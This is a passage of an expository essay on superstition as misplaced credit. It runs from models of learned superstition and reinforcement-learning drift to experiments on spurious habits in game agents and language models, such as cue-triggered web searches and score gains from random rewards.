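The learners in these models draw on their own experience, but people also learn superstitions from parents and neighbors. Someone who avoids the number 13, for example, has probably never had a bad experience with it. The economist Boris Gershman, quoted by Scientific American, points out that beliefs can persist for generations because children learn them from their parents.

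Copying can also spread an error through a group without any bias in how its members think. In the Zurich sessions where people could see earlier guesses, a person was about 70 percentage points more likely to guess red if all the earlier guesses were red than if none were. When the unequal costs exactly offset the higher odds of blue, some groups drifted toward red and others toward blue, partly because of what the first few people happened to guess. When the costs were equal, nearly everyone chose blue, so copying made little difference.

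Copying others may be a useful way to learn even though it sometimes passes on mistakes. In the study by Benvenuti and colleagues, participants kept up useless clicking by watching one another. The paper notes that social transmission allows improvements to accumulate over generations but can also prevent them. The by-product argument could therefore extend to culture, since inherited superstitions could be by-products of a generally useful tendency to copy. But that argument would depend on the benefits and harms of copying other people, which the three models don't include.

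How much a belief harms its holder should still influence whether it survives. In *On the origins of enchantment*, Seabright (2019) argues that the beliefs people depend on for survival are fairly close to the evidence, and that most false beliefs are optional. This agrees with Abbott and Sherratt's result that superstitions that do little harm are the most likely to last.

Some widespread beliefs, however, do serious harm. Planer and Sterelny (2024) describe many small-scale societies in which people commonly explain a death by someone else's occult behavior, and they consider this more puzzling than other researchers have realized. In early modern Europe, similar beliefs led to thousands of people being executed as agents of Satan. A model in which superstition survives because it does believers little harm cannot explain these cases unless the accusers gained something from the belief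 or most of the harm fell on others.

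## How a learning algorithm credits actions that did nothing

A learner can develop a useless habit without weighing costs or benefits. Suppose it chooses between two actions, A and B, and gets a reward with probability $q$ either way. Let $p$ be its chance of choosing A. After a reward, the chance of choosing the action just taken moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward 1. Without a reward, $p$ stays the same. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this rule linear reward-inaction and notes that mathematical psychologists developed similar ones independently.

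Each step has three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Change in $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Takes A, gets a reward | $qp$ | $+\alpha(1-p)$ |
| Takes B, gets a reward | $q(1-p)$ | $-\alpha p$ |
| Gets no reward | $1-q$ | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability gives the average change:

$$qp\,\alpha(1-p) - q(1-p)\,\alpha p = 0$$

A learner that prefers A gets more rewards after A, but each one raises $p$ only a little because $p$ is already close to 1. Rewards after B are rarer, and each one lowers $p$ by a larger amount. In the small model of Skinner's loop, chance pairings made a movement more likely on average, but that model included only the food that followed the movement. Food that follows other movements makes that movement less likely, and here the two effects cancel.

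Luck still moves $p$ on any given step. The variance of the change is:

$$qp\,\alpha^2(1-p)^2 + q(1-p)\,\alpha^2p^2 = q\alpha^2p(1-p)$$

The quantity $p(1-p)$ measures how undecided the learner is. It is 0.25 when $p$ is one-half, and zero when the learner always does the same thing. Since $p(1-p) = p - p^2$, and the average of $p^2$ rises by the variance while the average of $p$ stays put, one step gives:

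$$\text{expected new } p(1-p) = (1-q\alpha^2)\,p(1-p)$$

If every action brings a reward and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the expected value of $p(1-p)$ halves in about 69 steps. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, halving takes about 6,900 steps. The expected value keeps shrinking toward zero, so each learner ends up always choosing A or always choosing B. Of 1,000 learners that start at one-half, about 500 end with each habit. The average of $p$ stays near one-half, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would see no learning.

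### Habits formed by drift

Biologists call this process genetic drift. A gene variant that has no effect on survival can spread through a population or disappear from it by chance. In a population with $N$ copies of the gene, $p(1-p)$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - 1/N$ each generation, so a learner with $\alpha = 0.1$ and constant rewards drifts as fast as a population with 100 copies.

In *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022) derived a similar equation for a policy gradient algorithm, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Its terms correspond to selection, mutation and drift. When both actions bring equal rewards, the selection term is zero and only the mutation and drift terms remain.

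The same reasoning applies to language models that learn from an automatic grader. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the grader approves wrong answers as often as right ones, training favors neither on average, and the model shifts only because of which answers it happens to produce. Averaging over more attempts reduces this random shift. If the simple learner averaged 16 attempts before each update, the halving time would rise from 69 updates to about 1,100.

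If pigeons learned this way, chance would lead different birds to different rituals, but nearly all of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds came to do the same thing just before food. (This comparison is the author's own, and a pigeon is more complicated than the learner.) Drift could still produce a shared habit if every bird began with the same strong tendency, because the chance of ending with an action equals its starting probability. But then a bird that had never pecked the wall would have no chance of taking up pecking, and Bird 49 took it up without having pecked the wall before.

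A complete habit also requires learning steps that stay the same size. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares drift in language-model training to Pólya's urn, from which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. Each new ball is a smaller share of the urn than the one before. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colors, the share of each color therefore settles at a random value, with all values equally likely. A learner whose steps shrank this way would develop a lasting preference, but rarely a fixed ritual.

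Some learning rules weaken strong habits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, analyze a rule in which a rare choice causes a larger change than a common one. When there are two actions and a coin toss decides the reward, the learner's choices become more predictable on average while the chance of the first action is between 0.176 and 0.824, and less predictable outside that range. The permanent habit is therefore a property of the simple rule, and we can't assume that every algorithm shares it.

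### Subtracting the average reward

Many algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, often the average reward so far, and learn from the difference. A better result than usual strengthens the action, and a worse one weakens it. If the simple learner subtracts a baseline $b$, its average change is still zero, but the variance becomes:

$$\alpha^2p(1-p)\left[q(1-q) + (q-b)^2\right]$$

This assumes $p$ is far enough from 0 and 1 that a step doesn't overshoot. Without a baseline, the part in brackets equals $q$. If the learner subtracts the true average as a baseline, that part falls to $q(1-q)$. The table shows roughly how many steps it takes to halve $p(1-p)$ when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

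| Chance of reward | No baseline | Average reward as baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 | Never |
| 50% | 138 | 277 |
| 10% | 693 | 770 |

Subtracting the average reward from each reward prevents the habit if the reward is certain, but makes little difference if rewards are rare. A rare reward is always far above the average, so the learner credits it to whatever it has just done.

Psychological models include a similar correction. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) describes the Bush-Mosteller model, in which a player is satisfied only when a payoff exceeds what they have come to expect. If the same action keeps bringing the same payoff, satisfaction fades to zero.

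Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward gives a learner no information about which action is best. Without a baseline, the added constant would still make the simple learner take larger steps and form its habit sooner.

A baseline that is too low can even make a learner settle on a worthless action. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, simulated learners with one action that always earned 1 and another that always earned 0, and set the baseline to −1. Earning nothing then counted as better than expected, so the worthless action became more probable every time a learner took it. At the three step sizes tested, 5, 14 and 22 percent of the learners settled on it, with the highest share at the largest step size. Chung and colleagues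 also proved that such a learner can repeat the worse action forever.

They called this behavior "committal". In another example, with three actions, learners that used the expected reward as the baseline settled on the best action, while some that used the baseline that minimized noise got stuck on the second best. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also explores the idea that a baseline may help more by preventing early commitment than by reducing noise.

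### Learning values and continuing to explore

Another kind of learner keeps an estimate of each action's average reward, called an action value. After every choice, it moves the chosen action's value toward the reward that followed. If it keeps trying both actions, both values approach $q$ and give no reason to prefer either action.

But the learner may stop trying one of the two actions. Suppose both values start at zero and the learner is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the higher value and breaks ties at random. The first reward raises one value above zero. Later failures lower that value but never return it to zero, so the learner repeats its first rewarded action forever.

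It would do so even if the other action were much better. If A is rewarded 10 percent of the time and B 90 percent, A still produces the first reward in one case out of ten, and those learners never find out about B. Their estimate of A can be accurate, but their estimate of B stays wrong because they no longer test it.

Occasional random choices solve this problem. A learner that chooses at random on 10 percent of its steps takes each action at least 5 percent of the time, so both values eventually approach $q$. Chung and colleagues proved that their learners find the best action if they keep trying every action often enough.

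We can represent exploration in the simple learner by moving $p$ slightly back toward one-half after each step. If $p$ moves 1 percent of the way back, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and every action brings a reward, the learner never settles permanently on one action. But $p$ still varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.29, so an observer would often see what looked like a ritual. Moving $p$ 10 percent of the way back reduces the standard deviation to 0.10.

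Weakening an action after a failure has a similar effect. For two actions that fail with probabilities $c_1$ and $c_2$, *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal* (2026) gives the balance point of the standard rule as:

$$p = \frac{c_2}{c_1+c_2}$$

If both actions fail equally often, this is one-half. If neither ever fails, nothing pulls the learner back, and drift takes over again.

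Designers of language models often use a different restraint, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting behavior. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that two common algorithms without the penalty eventually settle on one of several equally good actions. With the penalty, one of the algorithms keeps the good actions in their original proportions. Keeping those proportions prevents a new useless habit but preserves any that the model started with.

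Useless steps can also spread alongside useful ones. Suppose a plain solution and one with a needless extra step both succeed, while other attempts fail. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) calculates that GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, leaves the ratio between the two successful solutions unchanged on average, though chance can shift it. Rad and colleagues model the same algorithm differently and find that whichever successful solution starts out more common grows relative to the other, even without chance. In their model, if the solution with the needless step starts out slightly more common than the plain one, training makes it nearly universal.

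*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that small implementation details can make a learning algorithm settle on a few choices, even if in theory it should keep its choices varied.

### Crediting all recent actions

So far, each reward has immediately followed one action. When rewards come later, an algorithm can use an eligibility trace, a record of recent actions that fades with time. A reward then strengthens every action still in the record, with the most recent strengthened most.

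Suppose a pigeon pulls a string that opens a feeder, makes two idle movements, and then gets food. If the trace keeps 80 percent of its strength from one action to the next, pulling the string gets a credit of 0.64, which is less than the credit for either the first idle movement (0.8) or the second (1).

Repetition usually corrects this, because the bird pulls the string before every meal but makes any particular idle movement before only some of them. Repetition doesn't help if the bird makes the same idle movement during every wait. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an investor who attributes an asset's overnight crash to his choice of tie, and suggests that we can often regard superstition as "a failure of credit assignment".

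When rewards don't depend on the learner's actions, a trace can make drift faster or slower. The following figures assume that rewards are far enough apart that no action gets credit from two of them. An ordinary trace with the same 80 percent rule gives out more total credit than crediting only the last action, and makes the variance of each step about 2.8 times as large. If the learner instead divides a single unit of credit among its recent actions, the variance is one-ninth of what it would be if only the last action got credit. Each reward then strengthens a sample of the learner's recent actions, which resembles its existing habits more closely than any one action does.

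When language models are trained to reason, credit often doesn't fade. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a paper from Meta, explains that standard methods give the same credit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. A pointless remark in a correct solution therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

### The price of a useless ritual

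A learner that compares its results with and without a ritual will eventually find out that the ritual is a waste, but this can take very long. Suppose a reward of 1 comes half the time either way, the ritual costs 0.02, and the learner sees only the net result. With $n$ trials of each option, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. For the true difference to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the learner needs:

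$$n = 0.5\left(\frac{1.96}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}800$$

That is 4,800 trials with the ritual and 4,800 without it, which would take 240 days at the 40 meals a day that Timberlake and Lucas gave their pigeons. Even then, chance would hide the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 9,800 trials of each option. About 1,200 of each would be enough if the ritual's penalty were twice as large, and one of each would be enough if the reward always came.

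Such a small loss also does little to stop drift unless learning is slow. Suppose the ritual lowers the chance of a reward from 50 to 48 percent, which is the same average loss. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a simple learner that starts by performing the ritual half the time has about a 40 percent chance of ending up performing it every time if $\alpha = 0.1$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the chance is about 2 percent, because slower learning gives the small difference in reward more time to outweigh luck.

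### Asking what would have happened otherwise

Rehn proposes correcting the investor's mistake by asking whether the asset would still have crashed if he had worn a different tie. In counterfactual credit assignment, the algorithm makes the same kind of comparison, between what happened and what would have happened after another action.

One version, hindsight credit assignment, compares an action's probability given the later outcome with its overall probability. In the earlier example of a pigeon whose turning had no effect, the bird turned in 80 of 100 windows, and 40 of its 50 feedings came after a turn. Both proportions are 80 percent, so turning gets no credit. If food instead follows only 2 of the 20 windows without a turn, turning comes before 40 of 42 feedings, or 95 percent, and gets credit.

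Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary policy gradients strengthen whatever came before a reward, while the hindsight method leaves alone actions that had no effect. The hindsight method works only if its estimates are good, and the learner has to keep revising them as its behavior changes. In tests on 32 Atari games, their version beat a standard algorithm on 10, matched it on 8, did worse on 12, and did not improve beyond random play on the other two.

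One of these games shows how the algorithm can still credit actions that don't affect the outcome. While the player's ship was changing lanes and could not respond, the algorithm correctly gave no credit to any button. But three steps before a hit, it credited every action that kept the ship still, even though the ship's position no longer affected the hit. The ship was part of the later scene, so keeping it still made that exact scene more likely.

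Schubert addressed this kind of error by specifying which parts of a scene can influence later outcomes, so that the algorithm could ignore the rest. This version always did better than the original, and on several tasks it also beat credit based on time. But someone has to know the causal structure first, and a learner that already had this information would have much of what it needs to avoid superstition.

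A more direct approach is to retry from the same point. The Meta paper returns a model to an intermediate step of its reasoning and has it continue several times, so that differences in the results reflect what it did after that step. In a simulator that also repeated the same random events, the reward would be identical with and without a useless ritual, so one comparison, instead of thousands, would reveal the ritual's penalty of 0.02.

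The comparison is not quite as clean for language models. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that giving a model the same text again does not restore exactly the state it was in when it wrote that text. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on how the computer groups its calculations, can add noise to an estimate of what one token contributed.

If trying again would take too many resources, an algorithm can predict the result of the alternative. In *TRACER* (2026), an AI agent decides how much of each tool's output to keep, but gets only one reward for the whole session. A second model estimates how the later costs would have changed if the agent had kept one tool's output in full and made the same decisions about the others. If that estimate is accurate, a decision that made no difference should get no blame for a failure.

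*ASTERISM* (2026) varies the input instead. It keeps a model's answer fixed and compares each token's probability when the model sees all the images in a question with its probability when the model sees only the most useful one. This can identify tokens that depend on several images, but such a token may still contribute nothing to a correct answer.

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) found a related problem with text. The researchers measured how the likelihood of each token in the same reasoning changed after they added strongly positive or strongly negative prompts. Both kinds of prompt mostly shifted the likelihoods in the same direction, although they should have shifted them in opposite directions if the changes showed which tokens deserved credit. The researchers therefore ignored the direction of the change and gave less credit to the tokens whose likelihood changed most.

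## Experiments on false credit in trained AI systems

The comparison between artificial neural networks and Skinner's pigeons predates today's language models. In *Superstition in Artificial Neural Networks*, Burgos (2011) simulated small networks that received reinforcement whatever they did. Their responses still changed in lasting ways, through the same mechanism that had produced ordinary conditioning in earlier simulations.

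In two of the networks, every unit in one layer was connected to every unit in the next, and the superstition spread to all the responses the network could make. Pigeons differ because a bird can't turn in circles and peck the floor at the same time. A third network with fewer connections developed a more specific superstition. Burgos suggested that making the networks' responses mutually exclusive might have a similar effect.

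### A walk to the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained game-playing agents on four simple video games designed to mislead them. In one game, Invest, an agent could give points to three bankers, who disappeared and later came back with more. The green banker turned 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, the red one turned 7 into 15 after 60, and the blue one turned 5 into 10 after 90.

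Five agents, each starting from a different random network, learned the same odd routine. They collected the coins on the board, invested with the green banker, ran to a far corner and waited. When the banker returned, they ran back, invested again and ran to the corner again. Some always chose the top corner and others the bottom one. They would have earned more by waiting beside the banker, because they could have reinvested at once.

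Bontrager and colleagues compare this routine to the rituals of Skinner's pigeons. They assume that an agent at first wandered off after investing and happened to be in the corner when the points arrived. They did not test this, for example by changing where the agents stood when the first points arrived.

Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk took about as long as the green banker's absence, and suggest that the agents may also have used it to predict when the payment would come. The algorithm learned directly from rewards up to five steps ahead and relied on its own estimates of later rewards. Credit for a payment 30 steps away therefore had to pass back through its estimates for the moments in between. An agent that walks can tell those moments apart by its position, but they look much alike to an agent that stands still.

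On this account, all five agents crossed the board because of the distance to the corner, and chance may have determined only the choice between top and bottom. Researchers could test this explanation by changing the banker's delay and checking whether newly trained agents wait at a different distance.

Among the pigeon experiments, the closest parallel to the agents' walk is the useless trip that Eldridge's birds kept making to an invisible sphere. Unlike the food in Skinner's experiment, the agents' points did depend on an action, investing, but the walk was useless.

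### Three kinds of false credit

A trained system can end up with a useless habit for at least three reasons:

- **Credit by chance.** A reward happens to follow an action, and the learner repeats the action. This is Skinner's explanation of his pigeons' rituals. Burgos's networks show that reinforcement can change behavior it does not depend on, though not that chance picks out one ritual. It is an untested explanation of the walk to the corner.
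- **Credit to a correlated cue.** Something irrelevant went together with reward during training, and the learner keeps responding to it after the two have come apart.
- **Amplification of an existing habit.** Training makes a common behavior more common, although the reward does not favor it.

Two recent lines of research on language models concern the correlated cue and the amplified habit.

### A cue that sets off a web search

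In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model that could call two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually need a search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually need Python. The model received a reward only for a correct final answer.

In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The three cues were a line that looked like a label from a web index, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags.

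They then gave the trained model each math test problem twice, once with the cue and once without. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, any difference in how often the model searched must have come from the cue or from random variation.

| Cue | Test problems | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index line | Grade school | 40.1% | 0.9% | +39.2 |
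| Web index line | Harder | 22.6% | 2.7% | +19.9 |
| Reference tag | Grade school | 21.3% | 1.2% | +20.1 |
| Reference tag | Harder | 9.5% | 1.8% | +7.7 |
| Answer format | Grade school | 9.5% | 0.0% | +9.5 |
| Answer format | Harder | 23.4% | 1.7% | +21.7 |

In models that had the same training without any cue, the difference was never more than 1.8 points.

Rewarding the final answer does little to correct this habit, because a model can search the web, ignore the results and still solve the problem. With the web index line, the model searched far more often on the grade-school problems, but its accuracy fell only from 84.4 to 83.0 percent. Training also included no cases in which following the cue was a mistake, because the cue appeared only on factual questions, where searching usually helped.

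Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably the answer-format cue indicated a factual question. When at least 80 percent of the questions with the cue were factual, the cue raised the search rate on the harder problems by at least 11.7 points. At 70 percent the cue had no effect, even though it was still somewhat informative, because only half of all questions were factual. A learner that tracked only ΔP should have shown a smaller effect instead of none. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers trained only one model per condition.

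Not every cue worked. When the researchers added programming cues, such as a code notebook header, to the mathematics problems, the model did not start using Python on factual questions. They suggest that a cue comes to trigger the use of a tool only if the model has learned to use that tool well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 percent on factual questions but stayed nearly flat on mathematics. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only two tasks, which also differ in other ways.

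The cue's meaning also mattered. When the programming cues appeared with factual questions instead, they raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model presumably associated web indexes with searching before this training began.

To remove the habit, Yang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducted half the value of a correct answer for each unnecessary call. The cue then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy in mathematics did not fall. But they report these results only on mathematics problems, where the model has no need to search. The penalty may have taught the model to search less in general, which would matter more for factual questions.

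This experiment shows credit going to a correlated cue rather than accidental reinforcement, because the cue reliably signaled during training that a search would help. The closest pigeon results are Epstein and Skinner's, whose birds pecked at a moving dot while it predicted food and nearly stopped when it no longer did. The blue disk in Morse and Skinner's work on sensory superstition is a weaker match because it never had a consistent relation to food.

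### Random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Developers often train language models on mathematics with a program that checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the check with a coin toss. After 300 training steps, the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 21.4 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding only certain wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

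Other models, including Llama and OLMo models, gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even the Qwen model benefited much less on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than its training data, where the various uninformative rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The random rewards themselves favor no behavior on average, as with the simple learner in the previous section. Most of them go to right answers, because most of the model's answers are right. But the training algorithm, GRPO, counts an unrewarded answer as worse than average, so assigning rewards by coin toss penalizes right answers as often as it rewards them.

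Shao and colleagues looked for habits that the training might have strengthened. Before training, the Qwen model wrote Python code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run it. Random rewards eventually increased that share to 95.6 percent. The model was right 60.9 percent of the time when it wrote code and 28.0 percent when it did not.

If these two accuracies had stayed the same, the additional code would have raised the overall score from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent, roughly half of the actual gain. So the model must have changed in other ways, or the answers that switched to code must have improved more than average. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

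Writing code does not always improve accuracy. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B used code in 92 percent of its answers but was more accurate without it, so strengthening that habit would have lowered its score.

### Clipping and common habits

If the rewards favor nothing, something else must have strengthened the coding habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much the model changes at once. Typically, the algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a fifth. A token that starts at 1 percent reaches this limit at 1.2 percent, but one that starts at 90 percent can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100 percent. Clipping therefore restrains rare tokens more than common ones, which could gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

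When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance. Some runs improved and others got worse, depending on the random seed, as we would expect from drift.

Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary learning signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. The smaller correction could still matter, because small pushes in a constant direction add up, while random pushes tend to cancel out. Their training runs are stronger evidence, because the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

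They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage to them. If $n$ of $G$ answers to a problem are right, the average damage in their model is:

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 if half are right but only about 0.9 if 15 are right, which helps explain why strong models train more smoothly. But the damage equals the entire useful signal that correct rewards would have provided, so random rewards leave none of that signal on average. The analysis therefore does not explain why scores go up with random rewards.

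### Problems the model had already seen

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival explanation, that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. When shown the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. It could not complete any problems from a newer set. Random rewards might therefore have helped it recall memorized answers.

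To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its accuracy on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) follows up on the same idea by examining Qwen models for the layers involved in retrieving stored answers.

Part of the original gain may also reflect a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format hurt the Qwen model's performance, and that training mostly brought it back to the level it reached without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the original team, reports that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the model's score by 19.4 percent without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers on this kind of training, including the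 one on random rewards, understate the models' original scores.

Memorized problems can't be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested versions of an OLMo model saved at different points in its development and found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Soon after the developers began training the model on more task-focused material, random rewards raised its accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5 percent.

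Luck played a large part in these results. Four of the eight runs produced most of that average gain. Across 12 versions from the same late stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8. Only three versions gained more than 10 points on average.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later version of a model on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained more, 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of answers and 13.7 versus 2.9 with the other. The same number of wrong answers happened to get a reward in both cases, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned before this training.

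*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, considers the mechanism an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues still favor clipping as the explanation but add that large gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability.

The increase in code is the clearest example of an amplified habit. It resembles the effect Herrnstein proposed, in which chance pairings exaggerate what pigeons already do most. It matches Staddon and Simmelhag's experiment less closely. Their birds also drew on an existing repertoire, but Bird 49's wall pecking was new, whereas the Qwen model was already writing code in most of its answers.

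### Pretraining in place of inherited behavior

The main alternative to Skinner's explanation is that food elicited the pigeons' rituals as part of their inherited feeding behavior. This has no direct counterpart in a language model, which has no such behavior to elicit. Its reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the model after it has answered.

Pretraining on large amounts of text gives a language model habits before it receives any reward. These habits can differ between model families, as feeding behavior differs between doves and chickens, which may be why random rewards helped Qwen models and not Llama models. When a trained model does something odd, experimenters have to ask, as they do with pigeons, whether reward training created the habit or only brought it out.

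The agents that walked to the corner don't have this problem, because they started as random networks with no habits from earlier training. They would suit a closer copy of Skinner's experiment, in which points arrive on a timer whatever the agent does. If each training run produced a different lasting ritual, and changing when the first few points arrived changed which ritual developed, it would be hard to dispute that chance pairing was the cause.
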